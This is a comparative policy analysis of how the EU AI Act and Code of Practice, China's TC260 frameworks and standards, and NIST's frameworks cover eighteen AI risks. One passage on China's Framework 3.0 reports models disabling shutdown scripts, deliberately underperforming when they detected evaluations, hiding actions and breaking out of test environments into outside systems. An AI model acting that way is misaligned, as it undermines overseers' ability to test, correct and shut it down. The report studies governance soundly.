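Article 55 requires companies to mitigate systemic risks but doesn't specify how. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of a Code of Practice, and published the final version on 10 July 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes its three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, of which only the last deals with systemic risk.

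The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* specifies four risks that every signatory must assess:

| Specified risk | What it covers |
|---|---|
| CBRN | Making it easier to develop, obtain or use such weapons, or making an attack or accident worse |
| Loss of control | People losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model |
| Cyber offence | Enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure |
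| Harmful manipulation | Strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers |

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. They first list possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code gives examples, including risks to non-discrimination, privacy, the environment, economic security and democratic processes, and risks from the concentration of power. Signatories then consider the nature and sources of each risk and decide which count as systemic for their model.

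This makes the wider list much weaker than the four specified risks. A signatory can consider discrimination, conclude that it isn't specific to the most advanced capabilities, and go no further, which it can't do with CBRN. The company then analyses the risks it has identified and compares the results with preset limits. It may release the model only if it finds all the systemic risks acceptable. The company chooses the limits itself, although CSET notes that setting them in advance makes them harder to relax just before a release.

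Outsiders will find it hard to check how seriously companies take the wider list. Signatories send full reports to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. They have to publish only summaries, and only when this is needed to assess or mitigate systemic risk.

Meta refused to sign the Code, while OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Mistral AI expressed support. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with Article 55 and show by other means that it does. Providers can rely on an approved code to demonstrate compliance, but the European Union states in recital 41 of the 2026 amendments that such codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators won't automatically assume that a signatory complies with the Act. Signing therefore has less legal value than CSET expected in 2025, when it wrote that signatories would benefit from such a presumption.

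### How discrimination and AI research lost their places

The first draft of the Code, published in November 2024, listed six specified risks. They were versions of the current four, plus large-scale discrimination and the use of models to automate AI research and development. By the third draft, in March 2025, only the four remained.

Dropping discrimination from the required risks caused more protest. Members of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the Act wrote to the Commission that month to complain that the draft made it voluntary to assess many risks to fundamental rights and democracy. They argued that a code of practice should not narrow a law that Parliament and the member states had agreed. Civil society groups, including the European office of the Center for Democracy and Technology, also objected to treating fundamental rights as optional.

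The critics had good support in the Act. Its definition of systemic risk includes negative effects on fundamental rights, and Recital 110 lists harmful bias and discrimination as examples of systemic risks, alongside weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

The drafters answer that a systemic risk must also be specific to high-impact capabilities. In a statement published with the final *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs call this the "core component" of the definition. Discrimination doesn't require an advanced model. A simple program trained on a company's past hiring decisions can learn to reject women, and a more capable model won't necessarily discriminate more. The drafters also assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have duties under this chapter, a scope that suits dangers only those companies can create.

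The drafters probably have the better argument about the definition's wording, since it requires a link to advanced capabilities as well as an effect on fundamental rights. But the recital is evidence against reading that link so strictly that discrimination almost never qualifies. Thousands of other products are also now built on a few very capable models, so a bias in one of those models can spread much further than a bias in one employer's software. This danger comes from the models' reach rather than their capabilities, but the Code lists reach among the features that can contribute to systemic risk.

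The critics got part of what they wanted in the final Code. It says that signatories "will draw upon" the wider risks when compiling their lists, whereas the March draft offered those risks for potential consideration. The final Code also names "discriminatory bias" as a possible source of systemic risk, but it doesn't require signatories to treat discrimination as a systemic risk.

The Act does deal with discrimination elsewhere, through its rules on high-risk systems. Those rules are a better fit for biased hiring or lending because they apply to the system that makes the decision. They don't help when someone asks a general chatbot for career advice and gets a worse answer because of her sex, since no high-risk system is involved. In July 2026, legislators also postponed the high-risk duties for hiring and lending until December 2027. Until then, companies have no active high-risk duties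 on discrimination, and discrimination isn't a specified systemic risk either, although the EU's general anti-discrimination law still applies.

The drafters must have had a different reason for removing automated AI research, because simple models don't pose the same risk. Only very capable models can do the work of an AI researcher. They more likely removed it because it isn't a harm in itself, but becomes dangerous if it produces systems that people can't control. In the final Code, the European Commission accordingly includes "autonomously creating or improving AI models" in the description of loss of control, and names the ability to automate AI research as a possible source of systemic risk.

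That arrangement covers a model that starts improving itself and escapes its developers' control. It is less suited to a company that stays in full control of its models but uses them to advance so quickly that regulators or competitors can't keep up. The harm would then be a failure of oversight or an extreme concentration of power, neither of which is among the four specified risks. The first draft would have required the company to assess the acceleration directly.

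### What the 2026 amendments changed

The European Union adopted the amendments on 8 July 2026 to simplify the Act, but they also added two bans to Article 5. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has prohibited AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material and systems that make realistic intimate or sexual images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent.

These bans correct a weakness in the original Act, which dealt with fake images mainly by requiring a label. A label may prevent a fake video from misleading voters, but it does very little for a woman whose classmates are sharing a fake nude picture of her, because the picture humiliates her even if everyone knows it is fake.

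The bans apply to providers of systems designed to make such material, such as "nudification" apps. They also apply to providers of general image generators that lack reasonable safeguards, if people can foreseeably and repeatedly get the material from them. A provider can therefore sell a system capable of producing the material if it takes adequate steps to prevent this and responds to reported misuse. The ban on intimate imagery does not cover cartoons or physically impossible depictions.

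Users break the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of making the material. But the Act doesn't count people as deployers when they use AI for a personal, non-professional activity, so a teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate at home appears to be outside the Act, though criminal law may still apply. The Act still covers the app's provider.

The other major change was a delay to the high-risk duties. The start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the eight areas in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Union blames the delay on the late arrival of technical standards and of the national authorities meant to supervise companies. That is a fair reason to wait, since companies would otherwise have had to comply without knowing what compliance involved. But the delay means that most of the Act's protection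 for job applicants, benefit claimants and migrants has not yet taken effect.

The duties do not apply to high-risk systems put on the market before the relevant date unless their design later changes significantly. Providers may go on selling new copies of the same version, so a recruitment tool launched in November 2027 could remain on sale to private employers for years without meeting the requirements. Systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030. The rule spares companies from redesigning products that were lawful at launch, but it also gives them a reason to launch before the date and avoid significant design changes.

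The amendments also weakened the Act in smaller ways. AI used only for convenience or efficiency no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Companies must now support their staff's understanding of AI, but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient. Most of the Act's direct requirements no longer apply to AI in machinery, and the Commission must write equivalent ones into the separate machinery regulation by August 2028. If it meets that deadline, the protection should move to another law without being reduced.

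### Weak and missing risks

Below, each of the eighteen risks gets one of the four coverage grades. The Act and the Code count as one framework because the Code explains a binding duty. A grade of 3 includes rules that don't apply yet but have a fixed starting date.

| Risk | Grade | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 3 | High-risk duties, from December 2027 |
| Privacy | 3 | Bans on facial scraping and some biometric sorting |
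| False or harmful content | 3 | Labelling duties and the two new bans |
| Politically forbidden content | 0 | No provision |
| Manipulation and emotional dependence | 3 | Ban on harmful manipulation; dependence hardly covered |
| Cyberattack | 3 | Security duties and a specified systemic risk |
| CBRN | 3 | Specified systemic risk |
| Loss of control | 3 | Specified systemic risk; human oversight of high-risk systems |
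| AI that automates AI research | 2 | Part of loss of control in the Code |
| Job loss | 0 | No provision |
| Concentration of power | 1 | An example in the Code's wider list |
| Environmental cost | 2 | Energy records and voluntary measures |
| Exploited labour in the supply chain | 0 | No provision |
| Foreign control of the supply chain | 0 | No provision |
| Military use | 0 | Scope exclusion |
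| A degraded idea of the human person | 0 | No direct provision, though the ban on social scoring comes close |
| Harm to AI systems themselves | 0 | No provision |
| Failures among interacting AI agents | 1 | Collusion and conflict named as sources of risk |

Even the recitals don't mention workers losing their jobs to AI. The European Union hopes in recital 2 that the Act will boost employment. It explains in recital 57 that AI used to recruit, promote or dismiss workers can affect their careers and livelihoods, but this concerns decisions about individual workers. The Code's reference to economic security could arguably include mass unemployment, but it is too vague to count as naming the risk.

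The Act's omission of job loss is at least partly deliberate. Recital 9 leaves EU and national employment law unchanged, including the rights to strike and to bargain collectively, and Article 2(11) allows member states to give workers more protection when employers use AI. Existing redundancy laws therefore still apply. The legislators seem to have left job loss to these laws, though most of them predate modern AI.

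Concentration of power gets a 1 only because of three words in the Code. The Act has no rule against a company or state gaining excessive power through AI, though it limits some of the tools a government could use to dominate its citizens, such as live facial recognition and social scoring, and reduces paperwork for small companies. Competition law covers some of what companies might do, but not a government gaining power over its own citizens.

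The environment features more prominently in the Act's text. Article 1 names environmental protection among the Act's aims, and the definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to the environment. But an incident requires something to happen or go wrong, and a data centre that uses enormous amounts of electricity is usually working as intended. Providers of general-purpose models must record the models' energy consumption, and according to the Future of Life Institute, the Code's documentation form covers energy use in training and operation. Regulators can enforce this duty, but a score of 2 is fairer than a 3 because no provision requires anyone to use less energy, and the form goes to regulators and business customers rather than the public.

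The Code also includes "non-human welfare" among its examples. The phrase most naturally refers to animals. AI welfare is an unfamiliar and controversial idea, so the drafters would presumably have mentioned AI systems if they had meant to include them. Harm to AI systems therefore stays at 0.

Military use also gets 0, but for a reason the legislators stated openly. The Act's rules on accuracy, human oversight and biased data don't apply to a system that helps an army choose targets, even though errors there could be far more serious than in hiring. The grade doesn't measure whether international law or national defence ministries deal with the risk adequately.

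The Act also leaves out labour in the supply chain, which is harder to explain. It often refers to the AI value chain, meaning the businesses that supply models, software and components to one another. Its rules on training data mention labelling and annotation, but only as steps that affect the quality of the data. A company could meet all of the Act's requirements for accurate labels even if the people who produced them worked in abusive conditions. The EU's separate law on corporate due diligence may cover some abuses by suppliers.

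## What do China's national standards leave out?

China's documents list several risks that the AI Act omits, including job loss and dependence on foreign chips, but most appear only in voluntary guidance. The standard that matters most to chatbot companies deals almost entirely with what chatbots write. Neither the guidance nor the standard treats the Chinese state's own use of AI as a danger.

### Guidance and standards

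TC260's standards are more exact than its voluntary framework. The most important one here is GB/T 45654-2025, which sets basic security requirements for generative AI services and took effect in November 2025. "GB/T" means a recommended national standard, but in practice providers have little choice about following it. Under a 2023 regulation, a company offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion must carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration. Officials rely on the standard when they review applications.

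CNCERT, the national emergency response centre for computer networks, organised the drafting of the framework's 2025 edition, according to the official announcement translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. Xinhua names other drafters for the 2026 edition, including a state institute for cyberspace research and the Cyberspace Administration's data and technology centre. The Cyberspace Administration guided both editions, so the change in drafters probably matters little.

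### The risks in the 2025 edition

Framework 2.0, published in September 2025, covers nearly thirty risks and, according to Sheehan and Singer, pairs them with technical countermeasures. TC260 divides the risks into three classes.

| Class | Source of the danger | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent | Flaws in models, data and computing systems | Unexplainable decisions, bias, false output, poisoned or leaked data, hidden backdoors, interrupted supplies |
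| Application | Mistakes, misuse and attacks when people use AI | Illegal or false content, cyberattacks, crime, weapons knowledge, manipulation of public opinion |
| Derivative | Effects of widespread AI on society and the environment | Job loss, strain on resources, weaker learning and creativity, emotional dependence, disruption of the social order, loss of control |

The derivative class differs most from the AI Act, because it includes harms that can't be blamed on a single product. For example, TC260 warns that disorderly construction of computing infrastructure is using up electricity, land and water. It also worries that people who rely on AI will become less able to learn, do research and create on their own.

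The 2025 edition also introduced a way to rank risks. SESEC lists five levels, from low to extremely serious. The level depends on how capable the AI is, what it is used for and how many people use it. A translation app with a few hundred users would presumably rank low, and a system that runs a regional power grid much higher. Sheehan and Singer find the scheme rather general and bureaucratic, but TC260 wants each industry's regulators to adapt it. Ten days after publication, the committee invited organisations to help turn it into a formal standard.

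Some of those industries already help draft guidance. In January 2026 TC260 circulated a draft guide to the safe use of AI, and its drafters included people from health, education, transport, broadcasting and banking, as well as from Alibaba and Huawei.

### How the wording changed

Comparing the 2025 edition with TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) shows which concerns grew and which the committee merely repeated.

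| Risk | 2024 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Job loss | Only a remark on changing views of employment | Labour loses value and demand for it falls |
| Views on work and childbirth | A challenge to the traditional social order | Almost the same sentence |
| Open models | Flaws in one model pass to others built on it | The same danger, and criminals can train "malicious models" |
| CBRN | Non-experts can make weapons more easily | Models absorb weapons knowledge that extremists could retrieve |
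| Loss of control | AI might copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control | The same, perhaps after a sudden leap in intelligence |
| Emotional dependence | No entry | Humanlike products make users dependent |

The new passage on job loss explains it in Marxist vocabulary, and Jiang (2025) quotes the explanation at length in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*. According to the passage, AI is changing the "forces and relations of production", and labour becomes less valuable as capital, technology and data become more important. This is a broader claim than that software will replace certain occupations, since it suggests that workers as a class will lose economic weight.

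In the newer edition, TC260 keeps as a separate entry its earlier warning that AI is upsetting traditional views on employment, childbirth and education. Neither edition explains how AI would change people's views on having children, a sensitive subject in China, where the population has been falling since 2022. TC260 describes the harm as a challenge to the social order rather than as a loss to people who wanted a family or a career.

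The 2024 edition partly covered the danger from open models, in an entry on flaws that spread when developers build on an existing foundation model. The entry didn't mention openness or the possibility that users would remove a model's safeguards, but its inclusion makes it harder to say that the whole subject was missing until 2025.

TC260 went further in Framework 3.0, the 2026 edition, by comparing open and closed models. Users can remove or weaken an open model's safeguards, and its developer can't fix every copy in circulation. With a closed model, the company alone decides on the safeguards, outsiders struggle to audit them, and users can't adjust them. The comparison is convenient for the many leading Chinese developers that release open models, but both sets of criticisms are reasonable.

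The 2025 edition changes less on CBRN than it first appears to. Sheehan and Singer consider its passage on the subject perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that modern AI models inevitably acquire knowledge with both civilian and military uses in training. But the countermeasure they quote, keeping sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of training, was already in the 2024 edition in nearly identical words. That edition also recommended tracing what customers use AI systems for, to prevent them from being used to make weapons.

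In 2025 TC260 expressed concern about retrieval tools, which let a model look up documents while it answers a question. The older remedy of removing documents from the training data only partly addresses this concern, because a model can still find those documents later. Other official texts are narrower still. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, the government's arms control white paper raised the combination of AI and dual-use chemicals but no other CBRN risk from AI.

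The treatment of loss of control has changed most over the three editions. In 2024 TC260 put it under ethics, and the countermeasures there had little to do with it. TC260 recommended filtering data to prevent discrimination, and emergency controls for AI in key sectors. The 2025 edition made preventing loss of control a governing principle and added that humans must keep the final decision at critical stages. It also proposed circuit breakers and one-click controls for extreme situations.

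By 2026 TC260 could cite reported incidents. Besides the models that disabled shutdown scripts, Framework 3.0 describes models that noticed they were being evaluated and deliberately performed worse or hid what they had done. Others broke out of test environments and into real outside systems to improve their scores. The committee concludes that safety tests become less reliable if models behave differently when they detect a test.

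Official opinion is less settled on how urgent the problem is. AI Safety in China reports that a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that very advanced AI might escape control, but ranked this a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely to happen soon. In November 2026 the Communist Party's theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. But the article doesn't call for slower development, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

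China went from not listing emotional dependence as an AI risk to having a binding regulation on it in less than two years. TC260 first warned about it in September 2025, and in 2026 extended the warning to companion and care robots, whose users may become dependent on them or mistake them for people. Interim measures on humanlike AI services took effect in mid-July 2026, according to 工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心. A public draft from December 2025 would have required providers to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use.

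### Testing what a chatbot writes

GB/T 45654-2025 specifies how providers should secure their training data and models, and what they should test before they apply to register. TC260 published an earlier version in February 2024, and the national standard keeps that version's list of 31 risks in five groups.

| Group | Number of risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Content that violates core socialist values | 8 | Subversion, separatism, damage to the national image, terrorism, pornography |
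| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, sex, age, occupation, health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Breach of copyright, leaked trade secrets, monopoly |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, reputation or privacy |
| Unreliable answers in specialised services | 2 | Serious factual errors, unhelpful answers |

The first group is entirely about content security, which means keeping politically or socially forbidden material out of AI output. Three of its eight entries are plainly political: subverting the state, harming national security or the country's image, and promoting separatism or instability. Four others cover terrorism and extremism, ethnic hatred, violence and pornography, and harmful falsehoods. The last covers anything else that Chinese law prohibits.

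This group contains eight of the 31 risks, and the tests give it and the discrimination group extra weight. The 2024 version specifies a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, with at least 50 for each of the 17 risks in those two groups but only 20 for each of the other 14. The provider then asks the model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.

A further test measures refusals. The provider writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, covering the same 17 risks, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those sampled. Another 500 are questions that it should answer, and it may refuse no more than 5% of these. They include questions about China's political system, history and national heroes, so a company can't pass by building a chatbot that avoids every mention of politics.

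The requirements also cover training data. Providers must check a random sample of at least 4,000 items by hand, and at least 96% of the sample must be acceptable. They must also reject any source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful.

None of the 31 entries concerns weapons of mass destruction, loss of control or job loss. Instructions for making a nerve agent would presumably be prohibited under national security or the catch-all entry. But no entry requires providers to test for them specifically, so a model could pass without anyone finding out how much it knew about chemical weapons. The list also covers only training data and output, so an agent that deleted a customer's files without writing anything offensive would not fail on any entry.

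The guidance shows the same concern with content in less obvious places. TC260's 2024 list said AI-generated content could threaten "ideological security" as well as life, property and national security. It also warned of "cognitive warfare", in which social media bots shape public values and determine what people discuss. Even the 2026 entry on attacks that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards gives illegal information as the result, though a Western security researcher would be at least as likely to mention stolen data.

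### Why the binding rules are mostly about content

Sheehan and Singer call control over politically sensitive content the core driver of China's binding AI rules up to October 2025, with privacy, discrimination and effects on workers playing a supplementary role. They attribute this order to the Communist Party's priorities, which include control of information as a high priority, and they didn't expect content to stop being the main concern. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* similarly describes regulation in the same period as centred on generative AI, registration, content moderation and data compliance.

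The standards probably also focus on content partly because it is easier to test than many other risks. An examiner can ask a chatbot about separatism and mark the reply, but no equally simple test can establish whether a model would resist being shut down. Sheehan and Singer describe the science of measuring AI risks as immature everywhere, and say China's evaluations of frontier risks lag behind those in the United States.

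This practical explanation works better for loss of control than for employment. A government could protect workers without examining a model, for example by making employers give longer notice or pay for retraining. The lack of rules on job loss in the standards must therefore have another cause.

Wang Zhiwei, who heads a division at the regulator's data and technology centre, told the state broadcaster CCTV in September 2026 that China urgently needed routine professional tests for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of models' safeguards. Weak safeguards also affect content security, because a chatbot that passes a test of 1,000 standard questions may still produce prohibited content for a determined user.

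The emphasis on content weakened somewhat in 2026. On 8 May the Cyberspace Administration and two other agencies issued a policy on AI agents, which Geopolitechs describes as the first in China to treat agents as a separate subject of governance. In July the authorities approved the drafting of the mandatory standard on agents, which could go further. It would give a regulator a direct basis for penalising an unsafe agent, regardless of what the agent wrote. On 31 July a spokesman for the main planning agency said the government would also speed up work on a general AI law, according to 工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心.

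### Cut off from foreign chips

The GB/T list includes only risks that arise inside China, while the framework also covers one that comes from other governments. In 2024 TC260 warned that "certain countries" might use technology barriers and export restrictions to disrupt the supply of chips, software and tools. The 2026 edition repeats the warning, adds "services" to the supplies at risk and refers to technological monopoly. TC260 doesn't name a country, but the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022.

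An export ban is a strange thing to list among the inherent risks, alongside faulty components and vulnerable computing networks, because it is a political decision and not a defect in the technology. For a Chinese developer, though, the effect can be much the same, since training stops if the chips don't arrive.

The 2024 edition tells developers to consider supply-chain security, track vulnerabilities and repair them promptly. These remedies help when a chip has a hidden weakness, but not when an embargo stops a company from buying the chip. According to Geopolitechs, the 2025 edition added supply-chain security to the governance measures.

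TC260 objects more to other countries' restrictions than to export controls in general. In the 2024 edition, it also tells Chinese developers who offer models abroad to comply with export controls.

The concern extends to finished models. ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026) reports that Chinese authorities regard closed American systems, such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as national security risks. Developers in China prefer open models partly because they can inspect and change them. This helps explain why the 2026 edition criticises closed models for opaque rules and safeguards that outsiders can't verify.

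### The state's own use of AI

The 2024 edition has no entry on state surveillance, and neither SESEC nor Sheehan and Singer report one among the 2025 additions. Wen Yuheng told China Central Television about new material in the 2026 edition on agents, robots, open-source software and supply chains, but China Daily's excerpts from the interview don't mention surveillance. The later editions therefore probably omit state surveillance too, though a single sentence in either one could change the score from 0 to 1.

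In 2024 TC260 warned that AI could discriminate by analysing people's behaviour, social and economic status, and personality, then sorting them into groups for unequal treatment. That description would fit a government scoring system as well as an insurance company's, but TC260 didn't mention governments. Because TC260 defined the harm as discrimination, its warning doesn't cover a camera network that tracks everyone equally, even if the network scares people away from protests.

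The same edition calls for strict measures against the abuse of AI systems that profile users' identity, preferences and thinking from their queries. This could protect people from intrusive chatbot companies. But AGORA's editors class the framework as applying primarily to the private sector rather than the government, so the provision probably does not limit the police. The AI Act, by contrast, restricts live facial recognition by the police and bans harmful social scoring by both public authorities and companies.

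The standards treat concentration of power similarly. GB/T 45654-2025 lists the use of algorithms, data or platforms to create a monopoly, and TC260 objects to technological monopoly by foreign countries. Both entries concern power held by someone other than the Chinese government. The documents don't cover the risk that officials might use AI to remove the remaining checks on their own power. This omission seems unlikely to be an oversight because, as the legal scholar Zhang Linghan explains, the amended Cybersecurity Law (in force since January 2026) places cybersecurity work under Communist Party leadership.

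The standard partly addresses excessive censorship through its 5% ceiling on wrongful refusals, which limits how cautious a provider can be and helps people asking ordinary questions about Chinese history. But the ceiling applies only to questions that the provider has classified as safe, and it does not protect a user whose question is lawful but embarrassing to an official. The standard also has no test for whether a model suppresses accurate criticism of the government.

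The 2024 edition doesn't cover military use. Its entry on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons concerns non-experts who might acquire them, and its entry on cognitive warfare concerns propaganda. Neither covers an army that lets AI choose targets. Unlike the EU, TC260 didn't exclude military use from the document's scope. ChinaTechNews reports that Chinese representatives at the United Nations have urged caution over military AI to prevent miscalculation and arms races. China has therefore left this risk at most to diplomatic statements, which impose no duties on its commanders.

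Harm to AI systems is missing for a different reason. Unlike the AI Act, TC260 has taken the possibility of self-aware AI seriously since the first edition of its framework. But it treats self-awareness only as a step towards AI seizing control from humans, and doesn't consider whether a self-aware system could suffer or whether people would owe it anything.

The 2024 and 2026 editions both mention the people who label training data, but only because their mistakes can make a model biased or inaccurate. TC260 mentions that labellers may lack ability, but not that they may be poorly paid or have to look at violent images all day. The AI Act also leaves out these risks to labellers.

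### Grades for the eighteen risks

The grades below count the framework and the national standards together. Risks in GB/T 45654-2025 can score 3 because the authorities use its requirements when deciding whether to register a service. Separate regulations don't count, just as the GDPR didn't count towards the AI Act's grades.

| Risk | Grade | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 3 | Nine entries in the registration tests |
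| Privacy | 3 | Entries on privacy and personal information in the same tests |
| False or harmful content | 3 | Tests of answers and mandatory labels for AI-generated content |
| Politically forbidden content | 3 | Tests of training data, answers and refusals |
| Manipulation and emotional dependence | 2 | Warnings, with advice to users on overuse |
| Cyberattack | 2 | Detailed risks and technical advice |
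| CBRN | 2 | Advice on training data and end use |
| Loss of control | 2 | Human decision-making and circuit breakers |
| AI that automates AI research | 1 | Warning in the preface to Framework 3.0 |
| Job loss | 1 | Warning of falling demand for labour |
| Concentration of power | 1 | Monopoly by companies or foreign countries only |
| Environmental cost | 1 | Warning about electricity, land and water |
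| Exploited labour in the supply chain | 0 | Data labellers appear only as a source of errors |
| Foreign control of the supply chain | 2 | Warnings in 2024 and 2026, with advice on supply-chain security |
| Military use | 0 | No provision |
| A degraded idea of the human person | 0 | No direct provision, though concern about lost creativity comes close |
| Harm to AI systems themselves | 0 | Self-awareness treated only as a threat |
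| Failures among interacting AI agents | 2 | Cascading failures among robots, and an appendix on managing agent risks |

The scores of 2 for emotional dependence and loss of control understate what Chinese authorities can do or may soon be able to do. Emotional dependence now has its own regulation, so it is largely a delegated risk. Loss of control would rise to 3 if the mandatory standard on agents required a working way to shut them down, but the drafters have not yet decided what the standard will contain.

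## What does the NIST framework leave out?

NIST's two main AI documents don't cover the concentration of power, military use or AI that automates AI research, and they barely mention job loss. They do give detailed advice on bias, privacy, false content, cyberattacks and weapons knowledge. Unlike the EU and Chinese documents, they also include some protection for people who have to look at violent material while helping to train a model. The advice is voluntary because NIST develops measurements and standards and doesn't regulate companies.

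### A method for finding risks

Congress directed NIST to write the framework in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page, more than 240 organisations from business, universities, civil society and government contributed over 18 months. NIST wanted the result, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), to suit organisations of any size in any industry. It therefore contains no list of banned or high-risk uses. Instead it describes seven qualities of trustworthy AI:

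- accurate results that people can depend on
- safety for people, property and the environment
- security against attacks, and the ability to recover from failures
- openness about the system, and people who answer for its results
- explanations of how the system works and what its output means
- protection of privacy
- fairness, including control of harmful bias

The qualities NIST lists for trustworthy AI can conflict. For example, techniques that protect privacy can make a system less accurate when data are scarce. NIST leaves each organisation to settle such conflicts for itself.

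The framework also sets out four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Suppose a hospital wants to use AI to summarise patients' records. It governs the risk by deciding who is responsible and how much risk it will accept. It maps the risk by working out who will rely on the summaries and who could be hurt by a mistake. It then measures how often the summaries are wrong, and whether they are worse for some groups of patients. Finally, it manages the risk by deciding whether to go ahead, dealing with the most serious problems first and preparing to switch the system off if necessary. NIST divides the four functions into 19 categories and 72 subcategories, but says they aren't a checklist.

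NIST also doesn't say how much risk is too much. Galdon Clavell and colleagues use the example of published tests of an early GPT-4 model, in which testers gave the model email addresses and checked whether it would reveal them. It never did so without a demonstration of such a disclosure, but it revealed them in 51% of trials after one demonstration and 84% after three. A company following NIST's framework could run only the easiest test and report no leaks, or run all three and set its own limit for acceptable leaks.

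NIST makes one partial exception. If severe harm is occurring or catastrophic risks are present, it says development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" until the organisation can manage the risk. But the organisation itself judges whether it has reached that point.

This design makes omissions hard to identify. NIST asks organisations to consider effects on individuals, groups, communities and society. A bank replacing its call-centre staff with AI could list their dismissal among those effects, but nothing in the framework prompts it to, and the bank has an obvious incentive to leave it out. If a general instruction to look for harm counted as coverage, NIST would cover all eighteen risks, including any its staff had not considered. The grades below therefore count only risks that NIST names and advice that directly addresses them.

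### The twelve risks of generative AI

NIST's companion document of July 2024, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, usually known as the Generative AI Profile, does list twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse.

| NIST's name for the risk | Meaning |
|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Easier access to knowledge or designs for such weapons and other dangerous materials |
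| Confabulation | False content that a model presents confidently and that may mislead users |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Easier production of threats, incitement, hateful material and advice on self-harm or crime |
| Data privacy | Leaks, unauthorised use or de-anonymisation of personal data |
| Environmental impacts | Damage to ecosystems from the computing power that models need |
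| Harmful bias or homogenisation | Worse treatment or performance for some groups, and output so uniform that it distorts decisions |
| Human-AI configuration | People trust a system too much or too little, mistake it for something human or become emotionally entangled with it |
| Information integrity | Easier production and spread of content that blurs fact and fiction, including disinformation campaigns |
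| Information security | Easier cyberattacks, and new ways to attack AI systems |
| Intellectual property | Unauthorised copying of protected work, or exposure of trade secrets |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Sexual images of children, intimate images of adults made without consent, and similar material |
| Value chain and component integration | Data, models or software from outside suppliers that nobody has properly checked or can trace |

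Confabulation is better known as hallucination. NIST notes the objection that "hallucination" makes software sound human, and its profile treats thinking of AI as human as a separate risk. Confabulation is dangerous because the model sounds confident, so a doctor may trust a false summary of a patient's records and prescribe the wrong treatment. NIST's entry covers any generative model, while China's GB/T 45654-2025 has a narrower entry on errors in specialised services and the AI Act's accuracy requirements apply to high-risk systems.

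Homogenisation is a less familiar danger. If many employers screen applicants with products built on the same model, one flaw in that model can get a person rejected from every job she applies for, whereas separate flawed systems would probably make different mistakes. NIST calls this an algorithmic monoculture. It also warns of model collapse, in which a model trained on too much AI-generated data loses the rarer patterns in the original data and produces increasingly uniform output.

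The value chain entry reflects how companies now build AI products. They often combine a model from one supplier with data and software from others, and the training data may be too large for people to check. When the product fails, it can be hard to tell which part caused the failure.

NIST's advice on suppliers covers some harms to workers. It includes labour practices among the supply-chain risks that organisations should test, and tells them to assess how sexually explicit, offensive or violent material affects the health and wellbeing of people exposed to it during training and maintenance. This protection is limited because NIST sets no standards for pay or hours. The advice is also easy to miss because it appears among the suggested actions and not in the list of risks.

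The public working group behind the profile concentrated on governance, testing before release, tracing the origin of content and disclosing incidents. As a result, dozens of the profile's actions concern information integrity, many of them about tracing content, while only four concern the environment.

NIST also limited the profile to risks for which there was already evidence in 2024, leaving out "speculative risks" from more advanced future systems. It didn't apply this rule consistently. It gave CBRN weapons an entry, even though that section begins with what AI may make possible in the future and reports studies in which models gave minimal help beyond an ordinary search engine. It gave loss of control no entry. That choice was easier to defend in 2024 than it is now, when there is much more evidence to consider, including tests in which AI agents broke into outside systems.

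### The instruction to remove three subjects

In its AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to revise the framework. NIST summarises the instruction as "to eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change".

Read literally, this requires few changes. The words "misinformation" and "climate" don't appear in the body of the 2023 framework. Under one of its 19 categories, though, organisations should prioritise workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility when they manage AI risks, and NIST lists specialists in that field among the people who might help to design a system. The framework also has a subcategory on environmental impact, which may or may not count as a reference to climate change.

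The 2024 profile has much more material of this kind, including advice on checking whether carbon offsets work and an entire risk category, information integrity, that covers misinformation. NIST's summary of the instruction mentions only the framework. If NIST also applied the instruction to the profile, it could remove information integrity from the twelve risks, and it might shorten or remove the entry on environmental impacts.

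The administration's stated concern was free speech. Calling something misinformation means judging what is true, and a government body that encourages companies to filter it may discourage lawful political opinions. Supporters can also argue that technical guidance should stay out of disputes over hiring, and that companies of all political leanings are more likely to use a framework that avoids them.

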